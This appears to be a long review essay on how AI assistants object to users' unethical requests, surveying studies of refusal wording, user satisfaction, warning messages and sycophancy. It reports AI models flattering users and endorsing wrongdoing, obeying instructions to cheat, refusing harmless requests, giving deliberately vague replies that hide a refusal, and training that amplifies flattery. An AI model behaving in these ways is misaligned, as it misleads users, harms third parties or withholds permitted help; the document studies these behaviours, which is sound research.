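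In the experiment, the reply looked cooperative but was deliberately vague, with no indication that anything was missing, which makes it somewhat different from the partial compliance in the landlord example. Zheng and colleagues write of an "illusion of compliance". Some participants may have avoided frustration only because they hadn't noticed the refusal. They also rated each reply immediately, before they could discover that it was no use to them.

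An open version would tell the man, "Here is the usual layout. I've left the facts blank because your old landlord hasn't confirmed them." That contains an explanation and an admission that the assistant is holding something back, so it also resembles the explained refusal and the offer of an alternative, which both scored between the flat refusal and the vague answer. People would probably like the open version somewhat less than the experiment suggests, but it would still be the better reply because it doesn't mislead anyone.

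Motive made almost no difference to participants' ratings overall. Their ratings depended most on whether the reply matched what they had expected. Zheng and colleagues conclude that developers should concentrate on writing thoughtful refusals rather than on detecting bad intentions. But the result depends heavily on the harmless wording of the requests. Someone who asks for classic jokes and gets a refusal has reason to be puzzled, whatever he secretly plans to do with them, because nothing in his message explains the refusal. Motive might matter more to people's reactions when the request itself reveals it, as when a man types out his plan to empty his aunt's account and must know that the assistant has good reason to object.

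Motive generally had little effect, but participants given a malicious purpose reacted more negatively to a refusal than those given a good one. One might have expected innocent people to resent the refusal more. Perhaps playing someone with bad intentions made participants more invested in getting their way, but Zheng and colleagues could not confirm that everyone stayed in character.

Zheng and colleagues also examined replies from nine language models of the time and found that they seldom used partial compliance. They tested reward models as well, which are programs that score replies so that developers can train an assistant towards higher scores. Most of these gave partial compliance low scores, so companies that trained with them were steering their assistants away from the kind of refusal that participants liked best. This may not have been a bad result, because those replies were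 vague.

### Ethical refusals and technical ones

The participants in these studies made requests that researchers had written for them. Visitors to Chatbot Arena, later called LMArena, write their own requests, see answers from two models, and vote for the better one or declare a tie. In *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, Pasch (2025) used a trained classifier to sort the answers in 49,938 of these comparisons.

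Ordinary answers won 36% of their contests against a rival model, and many of the other contests ended in ties. Refusals on technical grounds, such as a lack of access to live prices, won 16%, while refusals on ethical grounds won 8%. The gap remained when the rival model gave an ordinary answer. Technical refusals won 13% of those contests and ethical refusals won 4%.

Pasch's category of ethical refusals includes replies with no moral comment, such as "I'm sorry, I cannot help with that request" when someone asks how to hack a computer, so the figures don't show that users hate moralising. Users may instead resent the thought that the model could have helped and chose not to. This would fit the research on human refusals that Fang and Zhao cite, in which refusing by choice provokes more anger than being unable to help. Ethical refusals and refusals from inability also answer different requests.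 Someone who asks for today's gold price can see why a model without internet access has to decline.

Pasch separately counted answers that raised an ethical concern but still attempted the task. These won 27% of the time against ordinary answers, compared with 4% for ethical refusals. After adjusting for the models involved and for features such as length, raising a concern while helping lowered the chance of winning by about 7 percentage points, while refusing on ethical grounds lowered it by about 37.

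Users mind an objection much less than going without help. The man who wants "sales manager" on his CV would probably tolerate a remark about accuracy if he still got the edit. This is useful for the lower steps of the ladder, where the assistant can voice a concern and still do what the user asks. It provides little evidence about the upper steps, where the assistant would tell users to be ashamed of themselves, because most models don't do that.

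The severity of the request made some difference. Ethical refusals won 11% of the time when an automated moderation tool had flagged the user's prompt as potentially harmful, compared with 7% when it hadn't. They won more often for prompts about illegal activity (15%) and hate (17%), although the second figure comes from only 41 refusals. These differences are in the direction that proportionality predicts, and they come from real users judging refusals of their own requests. But 70% of the ethical refusals were responses to prompts that the tool had not flagged, including jokes and questions about cheating in video games. Much of the overall penalty therefore comes from models refusing when they had little reason to.

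Among ethical refusals, longer replies won more often, as did replies closer in meaning to the user's prompt. Both measures are rough. A long refusal might offer a sensible reason and an alternative, or it might lecture the user at length, and Pasch's analysis doesn't separate the two.

Users can also switch to another assistant. Kireyev and Vitorino (2025), in *User preferences for large language model refusals*, used data from the same platform to model how people choose between assistants that refuse at different rates. They found that commercial models gave better answers but refused more often, which let weaker open models compete for risky requests. In reactance theory, switching is an easy way to regain a lost freedom. An irritating refusal may therefore send someone to an assistant that raises no objection at all. This doesn't show that companies should refuse less, because the votes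 measure what users approve of, not whether the answer was right.

### Two meanings of "direct"

Reactance research seems to favour indirect wording, while the robot experiments favour direct wording, which Mott and colleagues made half of their principle of bounded proportionality. A designer who read both might think that one was wrong, or that people want opposite things from robots and chatbots.

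Cox and colleagues use "direct" to mean a command about the user's conduct. Mott and colleagues use it to mean a clear statement, not a hint. Their blunt robot told Riley, "Your request is unacceptable," which is harsh but isn't an order. How clear a reply is and how controlling it is can vary separately, as in these replies to the request for a false reference.

| | Gives no order | Gives an order |
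|---|---|---|
| Clear | "I won't write this, because your old landlord hasn't agreed to it." | "You must not send a forged reference." |
| Unclear | "References can be a delicate matter." | "You should really think about what you're doing here." |

The reactance studies are evidence against the replies in the right-hand column, and the robot studies are evidence against those in the bottom row. The remaining option is a clear reply that gives no order.

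The details of the experiments support this reading. The polite chatbot phrased its advice as suggestions, such as that a salad might be a healthier option, but its recommendation was still clear. The robot's formal reply, which participants thought the most appropriate, stated the rule clearly and apologised for mentioning it. The slip-of-the-tongue chatbot, which mixed hints with sarcasm, annoyed people about as much as the commands did. The friendly and vague robots had the same faults and also did poorly.

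Some disagreement remains, partly because the researchers asked different questions. Cox and colleagues asked people whether a reply made them angry, while Mott and colleagues asked whether it was appropriate and likely to be effective. The answers can differ because a person can be angry about a reply they consider appropriate.

Clear statements can also annoy people. *Message reactance as a mediator of effects of alcohol and cancer risk* compared messages that expressed more or less certainty that alcohol causes cancer. The more certain messages provoked more reactance, which offset part of their effect on how risky people thought drinking was. If the same holds for ethics, "forging a reference is dishonest" will annoy more people than "this might be a bit misleading", even though neither sentence tells them what to do. Hedging would reduce the annoyance, but an assistant that is sure the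 letter is a forgery would be understating its view.

### "I won't write this" and "you must not do this"

A clear reply that gives no order is often a first-person refusal, such as "I won't write this." There is a good argument that this provokes less reactance than a command, because it concerns only what the assistant does and leaves the man free to write the letter himself. A command such as "You must not do this" claims authority over his conduct, which, according to the theory, people resist.

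The argument depends on which freedom he cares about. He might take for granted that he could write the letter himself, and expect the assistant to do what he asks. Cox and colleagues found that some participants thought of chatbots as tools and others as something closer to companions. To the first group, an assistant that won't write a letter may seem like a word processor that won't type. A refusal takes away the assistant's help, whereas he could still disobey a command. Pasch's figures are consistent with this, since users punished withheld help far more than an ethical remark.

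A fair comparison therefore has to keep the amount of help the same. Suppose the assistant refuses in both cases, once with "I won't write this, because your old landlord hasn't agreed to it" and once with "You must not send this, because your old landlord hasn't agreed to it, so I won't write it." The second reply adds an order. Reactance theory predicts that it will cause more anger, and it's hard to think of a reason to expect less.

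Nobody seems to have tested whether people react differently to being refused help and to being told how to behave. Cox and colleagues compared orders with suggestions, but their chatbots had nothing to refuse. Zheng and colleagues compared refusals, but the sample refusals they give all describe what the assistant can or can't do. Pasch sorted refusals by their reason, not by whether they told the user how to behave. An experiment would need at least four replies to the same request, two that help and two that refuse, with an order to the user in one of each pair. All the replies would need to give the same reason, and the participants would ideally be people who wanted the help.

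Real refusals also tend to blur the distinction between declining in the first person and lecturing the user. Zappavigna (2025), in *'I'm sorry Dave, I'm afraid I can't do that'*, analysed how chatbots regulate moral values when they turn down requests they treat as unsafe. The refusals open apologetically but then tend to raise the stakes by making moral judgements. For example, a reply might start with "I'm sorry, I can't help with this" and go on to explain the importance of honesty. Anyone testing first-person refusals would need to keep the whole reply in the first person.

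Designers could also try having the assistant remind users that they are free to choose. Cox and colleagues cite a study by Carpenter and Pascual in which people found a direct request less threatening, and complied with it more often, when it ended with such a reminder. This would suit the CV case, where the assistant could say, "The new title isn't accurate, but it's your CV and your decision." It would make no sense in the case of the aunt's savings, because the user isn't morally free to take them, and telling him the choice was his would contradict the assistant's objection.

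## Does an objection change what people go on to do?

People can resent an objection and still act on it, or approve of it and carry on as before. The ratings and votes in the robot and chatbot experiments therefore don't measure whether an objection prevents anything. Cox and colleagues counted changed plans, but these were only intentions about imagined situations. A smaller group of studies recorded what people did after somebody advised, warned or refused them. None of these studies had an AI assistant object to a user's own unethical request, so each provides only partial evidence.

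### Advice about lying for money

The most direct evidence on AI advice and honesty comes from *Corrupted by Algorithms?* (Leib, Köbis and colleagues, 2023). Its 1,817 participants each rolled a die in private and reported the result. Reports were worth 50p per point, up to £3 for a six, though the researchers paid only a tenth of the participants, chosen at random. Nobody could check an individual roll, but honest reports should average about 3.5, so a clearly higher average means some people lied.

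Before reporting, most participants read a short text that encouraged either honesty or lying. Other people wrote some of the texts, and GPT-J, a small open language model further trained on those, generated the rest. These results are for participants who did not know whether a person or a machine wrote their text, and for a comparison group that read no advice.

| Advice | Average report | Reports of a six |
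|---|---|---|
| None | 3.98 | 21% |
| For honesty, by AI | 4.00 | 22% |
| For honesty, by a person | 3.92 | 19% |
| For lying, by AI | 4.59 | 32% |
| For lying, by a person | 4.58 | 39% |
| (Expected if everyone is honest) | 3.50 | 17% |

Advice to lie made people lie more, but advice to be honest had no detectable effect. This was true whether a person or a machine had written the advice, and whether or not participants knew which.

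This comparison is weaker evidence against objections than it seems, because honest advice had less room to change the average than advice to lie did. Participants exaggerated by only 0.48 on average without advice, so honest advice could have lowered the average by at most that much, while advice to lie could have raised it by as much as 2.02. The estimate for honest AI advice is also imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from a fall of 0.28 to a rise of 0.31. That rules out a large benefit, but the experiment could still have missed a useful one, since a fall of 0.28 would remove more than half of the exaggeration.

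Leib and colleagues think the advice to lie worked by giving people an excuse. Among participants who knew the source of the advice, those advised to lie rated over-reporting as more justifiable (41 out of 100) than those advised to be honest (28). But the researchers asked this after the die roll, so some participants may have lied first and justified it to themselves later.

The honest advice also differed from an objection in that it came before anyone had proposed to lie, and the adviser had no help to withhold. Participants presumably already knew that reporting a false number was dishonest, so the advice may have told them little new.

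### A robot that protests

Briggs and Scheutz (2014) tested objections to an actual order. According to *Why and How Robots Should Say 'No'*, participants had to tell a small humanoid robot to knock over towers of coloured drink cans. They had just watched the robot finish building the red one. It knocked down the other towers when told to, but it protested when participants chose the red tower. If they kept repeating the order, it eventually displayed distress, and after three repetitions it obeyed.

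When the robot protested, nearly everyone who still had another tower to choose sent it there instead. Many later returned to the red tower and usually repeated the order, so the first objection often only delayed them. But about a third to a half of participants ended the task before the robot ran out of protests. The effect was similar in later versions of the experiment when a different robot had built the tower, when the robot did not look human, and when it protested in text. The text result is encouraging for chatbots, which often have no voice to convey distress.

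The protest itself had an effect here, since participants who persisted would have got what they asked for. But knocking over cans isn't wrong, and participants lost nothing by leaving a tower standing. Someone who needs a flat has a much stronger reason to repeat his request. The experiment also can't show that protesting more strongly helps, because the stronger protests always followed weaker ones. People who gave up late may have been responding to the distress or just to being told no again.

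### Warnings to people looking for illegal material

Field trials in Australia tested behaviour closer to serious wrongdoing. In *Effects of automated messages on internet users*, Prichard, Wortley and colleagues (2021) studied visitors to a working bodybuilding website that carried a fake advertisement for "barely legal" pornography, a lawful stand-in for child sexual abuse material. The 419 people who clicked on the advertisement did not know they were in an experiment. Some went straight to the entrance page of the supposed pornography site, while others first saw a full-screen warning. The researchers recorded who clicked "enter".

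All four warnings began by saying that the women shown were above the legal age but might look younger. Each then added one sentence, according to CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department database of crime-prevention programmes. Two cited health professionals, one about the risk that viewers would become aroused by children and the other about lasting distress to the people shown. Another said that police may track users through their IP addresses, and the last said that viewing the material may be illegal in some countries and lead to arrest.

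*Warning messages to prevent illegal sharing of sexual images* (Prichard, Scanlan and colleagues, 2022) reports a second trial, which offered free pornography to users who uploaded a sexual picture of a woman. The warning, endorsed by Australia's online safety regulator, said that sharing sexual images of people who look under 18 is a crime. One version added a cartoon of a man being arrested. *The effect of therapeutic and deterrent messages on Internet users* (Prichard, Wortley and colleagues, 2024) reports a third trial, which returned to "barely legal" pornography and compared a deterrent message with therapeutic ones, the kind that charities use to steer people towards anonymous help.

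| Trial | Message | Tried to enter the site |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | None | 73% |
| | Harm to viewers or to those shown | Up to 62% |
| | Police may track users | About 50% |
| | May be illegal and lead to arrest | 48% |
| 2022 | None | 60% |
| | Sharing is a crime | 43% |
| | The same, with the cartoon | 38% |
| 2024 | None | About 73% |
| | Deterrent, with image | About 35% |
| | Therapeutic, text only | About 40% |
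| | Therapeutic, with image | About 47% |

(The figures for 2024 are worked out from the published odds ratios and the published range of 35% to 47% for the three messages.)

These are large effects on real behaviour for a sentence or two on a screen. The messages in the first two trials were mild. They stated facts and risks without telling users to be ashamed of themselves.

However, part of the effect may come from the extra page rather than the words on it. In all three trials, people who saw a warning had to get past one more page than people who did not, so they had an extra chance to lose interest. In the 2022 figures, 78% of users who continued past the text warning then clicked "enter", compared with 64% of those who reached the same page without a warning. The warning page evidently filtered out less determined users, but a blank page with an exit button, which no trial included,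 might have filtered out some of them too.

Comparing one message with another avoids this problem, since every warned user saw an extra page, but the results are much less conclusive. In 2021, 52% of users who saw the message about arrest turned back, compared with 38% of those who saw the least effective message about harm. With groups of that size, a rough calculation puts the margin of error on the difference at about 15 percentage points, so the 14-point gap could be due to chance.

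The 2024 results for deterrent and therapeutic messages were also close. Among the messages with images, the deterrent one kept out about 12 percentage points more users than the therapeutic one, a difference at the edge of what chance could produce. The therapeutic message without an image did nearly as well as the deterrent. Mentioning the law may have a modest advantage, but offering help clearly didn't stop a warning from working, and it tells people where they can get support.

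Most of the offenders interviewed for *Pathways and Prevention for Indecent Images of Children Offending* could not remember seeing an online warning, and those who did had ignored it or clicked away. One recalled a message about illegal images and added, "I carried on." But people whom a warning had stopped early would be unlikely to appear in a study of offenders, so these interviews can't be used to estimate how often warnings succeed.

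### A chatbot on a pornography site

A much larger project combined a legal warning with an offer of help. From February 2021, Pornhub showed users in the UK a warning whenever they searched for terms associated with child sexual abuse material, and in March 2022 it added a chatbot called reThink, which gave scripted answers, mostly through buttons. Users learned that such material is illegal and that they could get anonymous advice from a service called Stop It Now.

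Scanlan, Prichard and colleagues (2024), in *reThink Chatbot Evaluation*, found that the share of searches that triggered the warning fell over the project. It was 0.101% in July 2021, when there was only a warning, and 0.080% in July 2022, with the chatbot running. When the company switched the chatbot off for most of July 2023, the share was 0.088%. This suggests that the chatbot helped a little. But users weren't randomly assigned to see it, and the company had changed the text of the warning twice in the two months before the switch-off. The study also had no figures from before the first warning appeared.

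Almost 82% of the sessions that triggered a warning triggered only one. Scanlan and colleagues interpret this as a sign that people gave up. It may be, but some search terms were ambiguous, and a person who typed one by accident would have had no reason to repeat it. Without a group that searched and saw no warning, we can't know how many would have stopped anyway.

Few users took up the offer of help. The chatbot appeared about 2.8 million times and received 1,656 requests for more information, or roughly one for every 1,700 appearances. Many people saw it more than once, so the rate per person must be higher. According to the evaluation, 68 calls or chats with the helpline came from the project. Even a few dozen people seeking counselling could make the project worthwhile. But if the fall in searches was real, very little of it can have come from people asking for help.

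The researchers also had trouble establishing what people did next, which is the question that matters most for an AI assistant. Users whose first action on the site was a prohibited search made far fewer searches afterwards, but they watched about as many videos as other warned users. The researchers suggest that these users may have found the search box useless and browsed by category instead. They could not tell whether anyone had gone to another website or to the dark web.

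### Harsh and gentle confrontation

None of the studies above compared a gentle objection with a harsh one with the same content. Psychologists have made this comparison in research on prejudice. In *Standing Up for a Change*, Czopp, Monteith and Mark (2006) led participants to make stereotyped inferences about Black people, then had someone confront them with more or less hostility.

Participants disliked being confronted, especially in a hostile way. They thought worse of the person who confronted them and felt bad about themselves. Afterwards they gave fewer stereotyped answers than people who had not been confronted, and the improvement did not depend on how hostile the confrontation was. In a follow-up experiment, participants also reported less prejudiced attitudes.

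So an objection can irritate people and still improve what they do. Reactance doesn't always lead people to defy the objector, and a designer who measures only annoyance might discard a reply that works. The hostile version caused more resentment but did no more good than the gentle one, so on these results a gentle confrontation is the better choice.

It would be risky to assume this also applies to someone asking an assistant for a false reference. Many people don't want to think of themselves as prejudiced, and they gain nothing by giving a stereotyped answer in an experiment. Confronting them shows them that they have fallen short of their own standards. The man asking for the reference may also believe that lying is wrong, but he hopes the lie will get him the flat.

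### Why an objection might work

An objection could change what someone does in at least three ways, and each favours a different wording. The person might learn something they didn't know, come to think they will be caught, or stop and think about something they already knew but had pushed aside.

If objections work by informing people, the best wording is specific and plain, and its forcefulness doesn't matter. A user who believes it is normal to draft a reference on a landlord's behalf might only need to be told that the landlord has to agree to it first. Calling the user a fraud would add no information about references. The die-roll result fits this explanation, since the honest advice contained little new information, but it hardly tests the explanation.

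If warnings work by making people think they may be caught, the assistant should name a believable consequence, such as that the new landlord may phone the old one. Prichard and colleagues favour this explanation for their warnings, and the legal messages did slightly better, which supports it. But naming the consequence could also improve the user's plan, since a man who learns that the landlord may phone could put a friend's number on the letter instead of giving up. It would also be wrong to hint that someone is watching if nobody is, and users who discovered the bluff would have little reason to believe the next warning.

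If objections prompt reflection, their timing and connection to the user's own standards probably matter more than how harsh they sound. A sincere question might be enough, such as "How would you explain this if the new landlord asked you about it?" The extra page in the warning trials may have worked partly by making people decide a second time. Harsh words could interrupt the user's reflection by drawing attention to the assistant's manners, although the hostile confrontations in the prejudice experiment did not seem to do so.

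The same warning that sharing certain images is a crime could inform one user, frighten another and make a third think about the woman in the picture. The trials recorded only clicks, so they don't show which of these happened, and the best wording for an assistant remains partly guesswork.

The evidence on how forcefully to object is thin but consistent. Mild, factual warnings were followed by large changes in behaviour, and harshness added no benefit in the one direct comparison. These studies don't suggest that personal blame would stop more people than a clear statement, or show that it makes people behave worse. The harm they found was to feelings and to opinions of the objector.

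The largest gap is that none of these studies varied the force of an AI assistant's objection and then measured whether the user went ahead by other means. The man can write the letter himself, ask a different assistant, or come back with a better cover story, and any of these might look like a successful refusal in the first assistant's records. Researchers could partly fill this gap by adapting the die-roll task. Participants would ask an assistant to write a false claim for a bonus, the assistant would refuse mildly or harshly, and participants could then submit their own claim. If the researchers knew the true rolls, they could count how many people lied anyway.

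## What happens when the assistant objects too little?

An assistant that wrote the false reference without comment would avoid nearly all the trouble described so far. The applicant would feel no threat to his freedom and would probably rate the reply highly. But the reply would harm the new landlord, and perhaps the applicant's own judgement. Researchers have recently measured how often language models approve of conduct that most people would criticise, and how this approval affects its recipients.

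### How often models approve

The largest study is by Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, which appeared in *Science*. They gave 11,587 prompts to 11 models, four of them commercial products from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google and seven of them open models from developers such as Meta and DeepSeek. For each model they calculated

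$$\text{endorsement rate} = \frac{\text{replies that explicitly approve}}{\text{replies that explicitly approve or disapprove}}$$

| Prompts | Number | People | Models, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| General requests for advice | 3,027 | 39% | about 87% |
| Conflicts in which readers had judged the writer to be wrong | 2,000 | 0% | 51% |
| Statements about harmful conduct | 6,560 | no comparison | 47% |

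The 87% figure assumes that the paper reports the gap between models and people in percentage points. The paper's summary says models approved of users' actions 49% more often than people did, and its detailed results give 48% for the advice questions. Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* treated the gap as a relative increase, which would put the models at about 58%, while The Decoder treated it as percentage points, which puts them at about 87%. Percentage points must be right, because the paper's chart labels the gap the same way for the second set of prompts, where the human rate is zero and a relative increase would be meaningless.

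The second set came from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they behaved badly. Cheng and colleagues picked posts that the forum had judged against the writer, so the human rate of siding with the writer is zero by design, though some individual readers no doubt disagreed with the forum's judgment. Still, the models sided with the writer about half the time.

The harmful statements are the most relevant here. They cover 20 categories, including deception and illegality. In one statement, the user thinks of pasting a former supervisor's signature onto some work and submitting it, which is nearly the landlord case. But the 47% excludes replies that took no clear side, which seem to have been the majority. For the median model, the figure is based on 1,432 of 6,560 replies, so explicit approval probably made up only about a tenth of all replies to these prompts. Whether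 the neutral replies did harm depends on how users read them. The models, which include GPT-4o, are fairly old by now, so current assistants may do better or worse.

### Approval and apologies

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two of them, participants imagined being the person the forum had judged to be in the wrong in one of four quarrels, without knowing the verdict. They then read a reply that either approved or disapproved of their behavior. In the third, 800 participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight turns. The researchers had set up the chatbot either to side with them or not to.

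Everyone then rated, from 1 to 7, how much they had been in the right and how willing they were to repair things, for example by apologising. The table shows how much higher or lower the ratings were after approval than after disapproval.

| Experiment | In the right | Willing to repair |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined quarrel, with warm or neutral style | +2.07 (62%) | −1.34 (28%) |
| Imagined quarrel, with reply attributed to a person or an AI | +1.55 (43%) | −1.04 (21%) |
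| Own conflict, live chat | +1.03 (25%) | −0.49 (10%) |

The effects were smaller for real conflicts, presumably because people already had firm views about their own quarrels, but they were still substantial for one short conversation. Participants in the imagined quarrels also wrote a message to the other person. Of those who had met with disapproval, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had met with approval.

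No group received a neutral reply, so the experiments can't show how much of the gap came from approval making people more stubborn and how much from disapproval making them reconsider. If much of it came from disapproval, this is some of the best evidence so far that an assistant's objection can change what people intend to do. But the evidence is about apologising for a past quarrel, and someone who still hopes to get a flat by lying may be harder to persuade.

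Another problem with the live chat is that nobody knew who had been in the wrong, because the researchers deliberately chose ambiguous, low-stakes conflicts. Some participants may have had nothing to apologise for, and an assistant that talked them into apologising would have given bad advice. The imagined quarrels are better evidence on this point because the forum had reached a clear verdict on them.

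Approving replies did as much damage in a machine-like tone as in a warm one, with no detectable difference in how right participants felt or how willing they were to make amends. A company therefore can't fix the problem by making its assistant sound less warm, and a warm tone need not do harm if the assistant's judgment is sound. Participants also rated the approving replies higher in quality, trusted the approving chatbot more and were more inclined to use it again. Many called it "objective" or "fair".

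An experiment by Hall and Hart (2026), published in *Computers in Human Behavior*, adds a comparison with an ordinary chatbot. According to *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다* (Lee, 2026), a Korean article about the research, 438 participants each picked a relationship problem that mattered to them and discussed it with one of three chatbots. One validated their views, another challenged them, and the third was a popular model with its default behaviour.

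People liked the validating chatbot more, enjoyed the conversation more and were more eager to use it again. Those who talked to the challenging chatbot felt they had learned more, and they wrote longer answers that explained their thinking in more detail. The default chatbot had similar effects to the validating one, so a company that makes no special effort to prevent flattery may already be selling a chatbot that comes close to it.

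Lee points out that people can feel they have learned something without making a better decision, and Hall and Hart did not track people's decisions. Each participant also had only one conversation. Over several months, someone might come to value a challenging assistant, or they might switch to another one in the first week.

### How training on approval produces agreement

Training can produce this result without anyone intending it. Developers commonly show people two replies to the same prompt, ask which is better, and use the choices to train a reward model that scores replies. If people choose the flattering reply slightly more often, the reward model will score flattery slightly higher, and training the assistant to earn high scores can turn that small preference into a strong habit.

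The arithmetic is simple in the standard version of the method. Reward models usually assume that the chance of a rater choosing reply $A$ over reply $B$ depends on the difference in their scores, $r_A - r_B$:

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Suppose raters choose an approving reply over an objecting one 55% of the time. The two replies' scores then differ by $\ln(0.55/0.45)$, or about 0.2. Training raises the assistant's average score while penalising it for moving too far from its original behaviour. In theory, training with a penalty weight of $\lambda$ multiplies the odds of the approving reply by $e^{0.2/\lambda}$, which is about 55 for an illustrative weight of 0.05. Although raters were almost evenly divided, an assistant that started out equally likely to approve or object would end up approving about 98% of the time.

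Real training combines many signals, some of which discourage sycophancy, but there is evidence that the preferences it draws on are biased towards it. Lee describes research by Sharma and colleagues (2023) in which both people and reward models favoured replies that matched the user's opinion, and sometimes preferred a well-written sycophantic answer to a correct one. Ethical refusals rarely won votes on Chatbot Arena, so training on those votes would presumably push a model in the same direction.

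This happened with OpenAI's GPT-4o, which became noticeably more flattering after an update on 25 April 2025. The company began to reverse the update three days later. According to Lee, OpenAI said this was partly because a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had weakened the signals that limited flattery.

Developers can reduce sycophancy fairly easily, at least in tests. Lee also reports a study by De la Rosa and Madisetti, who ran 1,280 conversations between eight models and simulated users with delusional beliefs. Telling the models not to reinforce beliefs just to please the user cut affirming replies by about 74%. The study included no real patients, so it doesn't show that anyone would benefit. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic now publish rules against flattery, but they still have a commercial reason to keep users happy.

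### Cheating through a machine

An assistant can also object too little by simply carrying out the request. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (*Nature*, 2025), Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues asked people to delegate a version of the die-roll task. Participants could tell an agent to report honestly or to cheat. In one study, 390 participants wrote their instructions in ordinary language, and the agents who received them were either people or language models.

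Nearly all human and AI agents obeyed honest instructions. GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet also carried out 98% of instructions to cheat as much as possible, and Llama 3.3 carried out 79%. In a second task, participants earned money and had to declare it for a tax that went to the Red Cross. The models obeyed about 60% of instructions to declare nothing. Across the two tasks, human agents obeyed only about 25% to 40% of the instructions to cheat fully, even though they lost money by disobeying.

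Köbis and colleagues then added one of three messages against cheating:

- A general reminder that dishonesty and harm violate principles of fairness and integrity.
- A specific reminder that reporting a die roll inaccurately is a form of dishonesty.
- An outright ban: "You are not permitted to misreport die-roll outcomes under any circumstances."

Each message appeared either in the system prompt, where a developer gives standing instructions, or at the end of the user's own instructions. The ban worked best, especially at the end of the user's instructions, where it cut the odds of obeying in the die-roll task by more than 99%. Without the ban, the odds had been about 49 to 1 for most models, so a rough calculation suggests that they would still have obeyed about a quarter of the time with it. GPT-4 was much easier to stop than the other three, and mostly refused after any of the messages.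 In the tax task, the specific reminder had no detectable effect in the system prompt.

These results are discouraging for developers who hope a statement of values will be enough. A company can't write a separate ban for every kind of fraud, let alone attach it to each user's message. But the four models date from 2023 and 2024, and the task was odd because a false die roll earns a few cents and has no obvious victim. The models obeyed less often when a charity stood to lose.

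In the earlier experiments by Köbis and colleagues, the people giving the orders were far more willing to cheat when they didn't have to spell out the cheating. About 95% of participants were honest when they reported the rolls themselves. When they had to write explicit rules for a machine, about 75% asked for honest reports. When they could turn a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit", only about 15% chose full accuracy.

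This suggests that a mild objection can be useful because it makes the user be explicit about what he wants, rather than because it rebukes him. Suppose the applicant writes only, "Get me a reference that will land me this flat." If the assistant invents a satisfied landlord without comment, he never has to ask for a forgery. If it asks, "Has your old landlord agreed to put his name to this?", he has to admit that the answer is no or tell a direct lie. Some people would probably drop the idea at that point. Köbis and colleagues did not test such a question, but it would be easy to add one to their experiment.

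### When a neutral reply sounds like a yes

Depending on its wording, a clarifying question can imply that the assistant is willing to help. Jackson and Williams studied this in *Language-Capable Robots may Inadvertently Weaken Human Moral Norms* (2019). Many robots at the time worked out what an unclear command meant before checking whether the action was acceptable. A robot could therefore ask which of two actions the speaker wanted, even though it would have refused both.

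Jackson and Williams found that when a robot responded to an unethical request by asking for a detail, people got the wrong idea of what it was prepared to do. The question also weakened their judgement that the act was wrong. The robot hadn't approved of the act, but people don't normally ask for the details of a plan they mean to reject.

A chatbot could easily do the same. If it responds to a request for a forged landlord's reference by asking, "Which dates should the reference cover?", the wording is neutral, but the chatbot has raised no objection and has treated the forgery as settled. It could object mildly with a hedged question such as "Has your old landlord agreed to this?", which is just as polite and leaves the matter open. An assistant should therefore decide whether it is willing to help before it asks how.

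Cheng and colleagues ran into a similar difficulty with text. They left a neutral reply out of their experiments because they found that people often took neutral replies as approval. In the study's 2025 preprint, they give the example of a user who states an opinion and asks what to do next. If the model offers suggestions without questioning the opinion, the user may conclude that the model shares it.

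This makes the large number of neutral replies to the harmful statements more worrying, though it doesn't mean an assistant must comment on everything. Somebody who asks for a synonym hasn't asked for a moral opinion and is unlikely to read one into the answer. The risk is greatest when the user describes a doubtful plan and the assistant helps with it.

### What moves a model's verdict

An assistant may also reach a sound verdict and then give it up. *Beyond Sycophancy* (Wang and Koch, July 2026) examined when models do this. Wang and Koch gave eight models 78 moral dilemmas, recorded each model's position on a scale from 1 to 7, then put the model under some kind of pressure and asked again.

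In the first experiment, each model read an argument for a position different from its own. Models closed 30% to 50% of the gap between the two positions when it was two points or less, but only 7% to 24% when it was four points or more. In 157 trials with these larger gaps, Claude Sonnet 4.5 never fully adopted the position argued for. This pattern didn't appear in a small set of factual questions.

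The second experiment changed only who was said to hold the suggested position. GPT-4o adopted the position 91% of the time when told it was the model's own earlier answer, 44% when told it was the user's, and 17% when told it was another AI's. Newer models were much harder to sway, though they still gave more weight to a position described as their own than to one described as another AI's.

In the third experiment, three other copies of the model argued for or against its position. The two less capable models lost confidence steadily as more copies disagreed. The five more capable ones kept their position against a majority, and some gave it up only when all three copies disagreed. Even then, they did so in about 42% of trials, compared with about 92% for the less capable models.

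These findings are more encouraging than those on flattery, because models don't simply agree with whoever spoke last, and the newer ones are steadier. But as Wang and Koch observe, a view isn't more likely to be true because it is close to one's own or has more supporters. A user who argued that forging a reference is "a bit naughty" might persuade a model more easily than one who called it admirable, even if his argument were no better. He might then be able to shift the model's view again, although the study didn't test a series of small steps.

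The dilemmas have no agreed answers, so a model that changed its position may not have made a mistake. An assistant that never revised a verdict would be a nuisance. If the applicant replies that his old landlord has read the draft and agreed by text message to sign it, the letter is no longer a forgery, and the assistant should say so and help. A useful test of sycophancy has to allow for justified changes like this one.

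### Telling tact from sycophancy

An assistant may adapt its wording to the listener, but it should not change its verdict because the listener is likely to be displeased. To test this, one can compare its verdicts on requests that differ only in how badly the user is likely to take the reply.

Suppose the applicant has made it plain that he will be upset if the assistant criticises him. Here are two possible replies:

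- "Finding a flat with late payments on your record is hard, and I'd like to help. I won't write this as your old landlord, though, because he hasn't agreed to it and the new one would be misled. Shall we write a letter from you that explains what happened?"
- "Everyone tidies up their references, and you did pay in the end, so I don't see anything wrong with it. Unfortunately, I'm not able to write letters in other people's names."

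Both replies refuse kindly. A second applicant might have exactly the same history but ask for a straight answer and not mind what it is. For that applicant, the first reply could drop its sympathetic opening sentence and keep everything else. The sympathy was tact, since the new landlord would be misled in either case.

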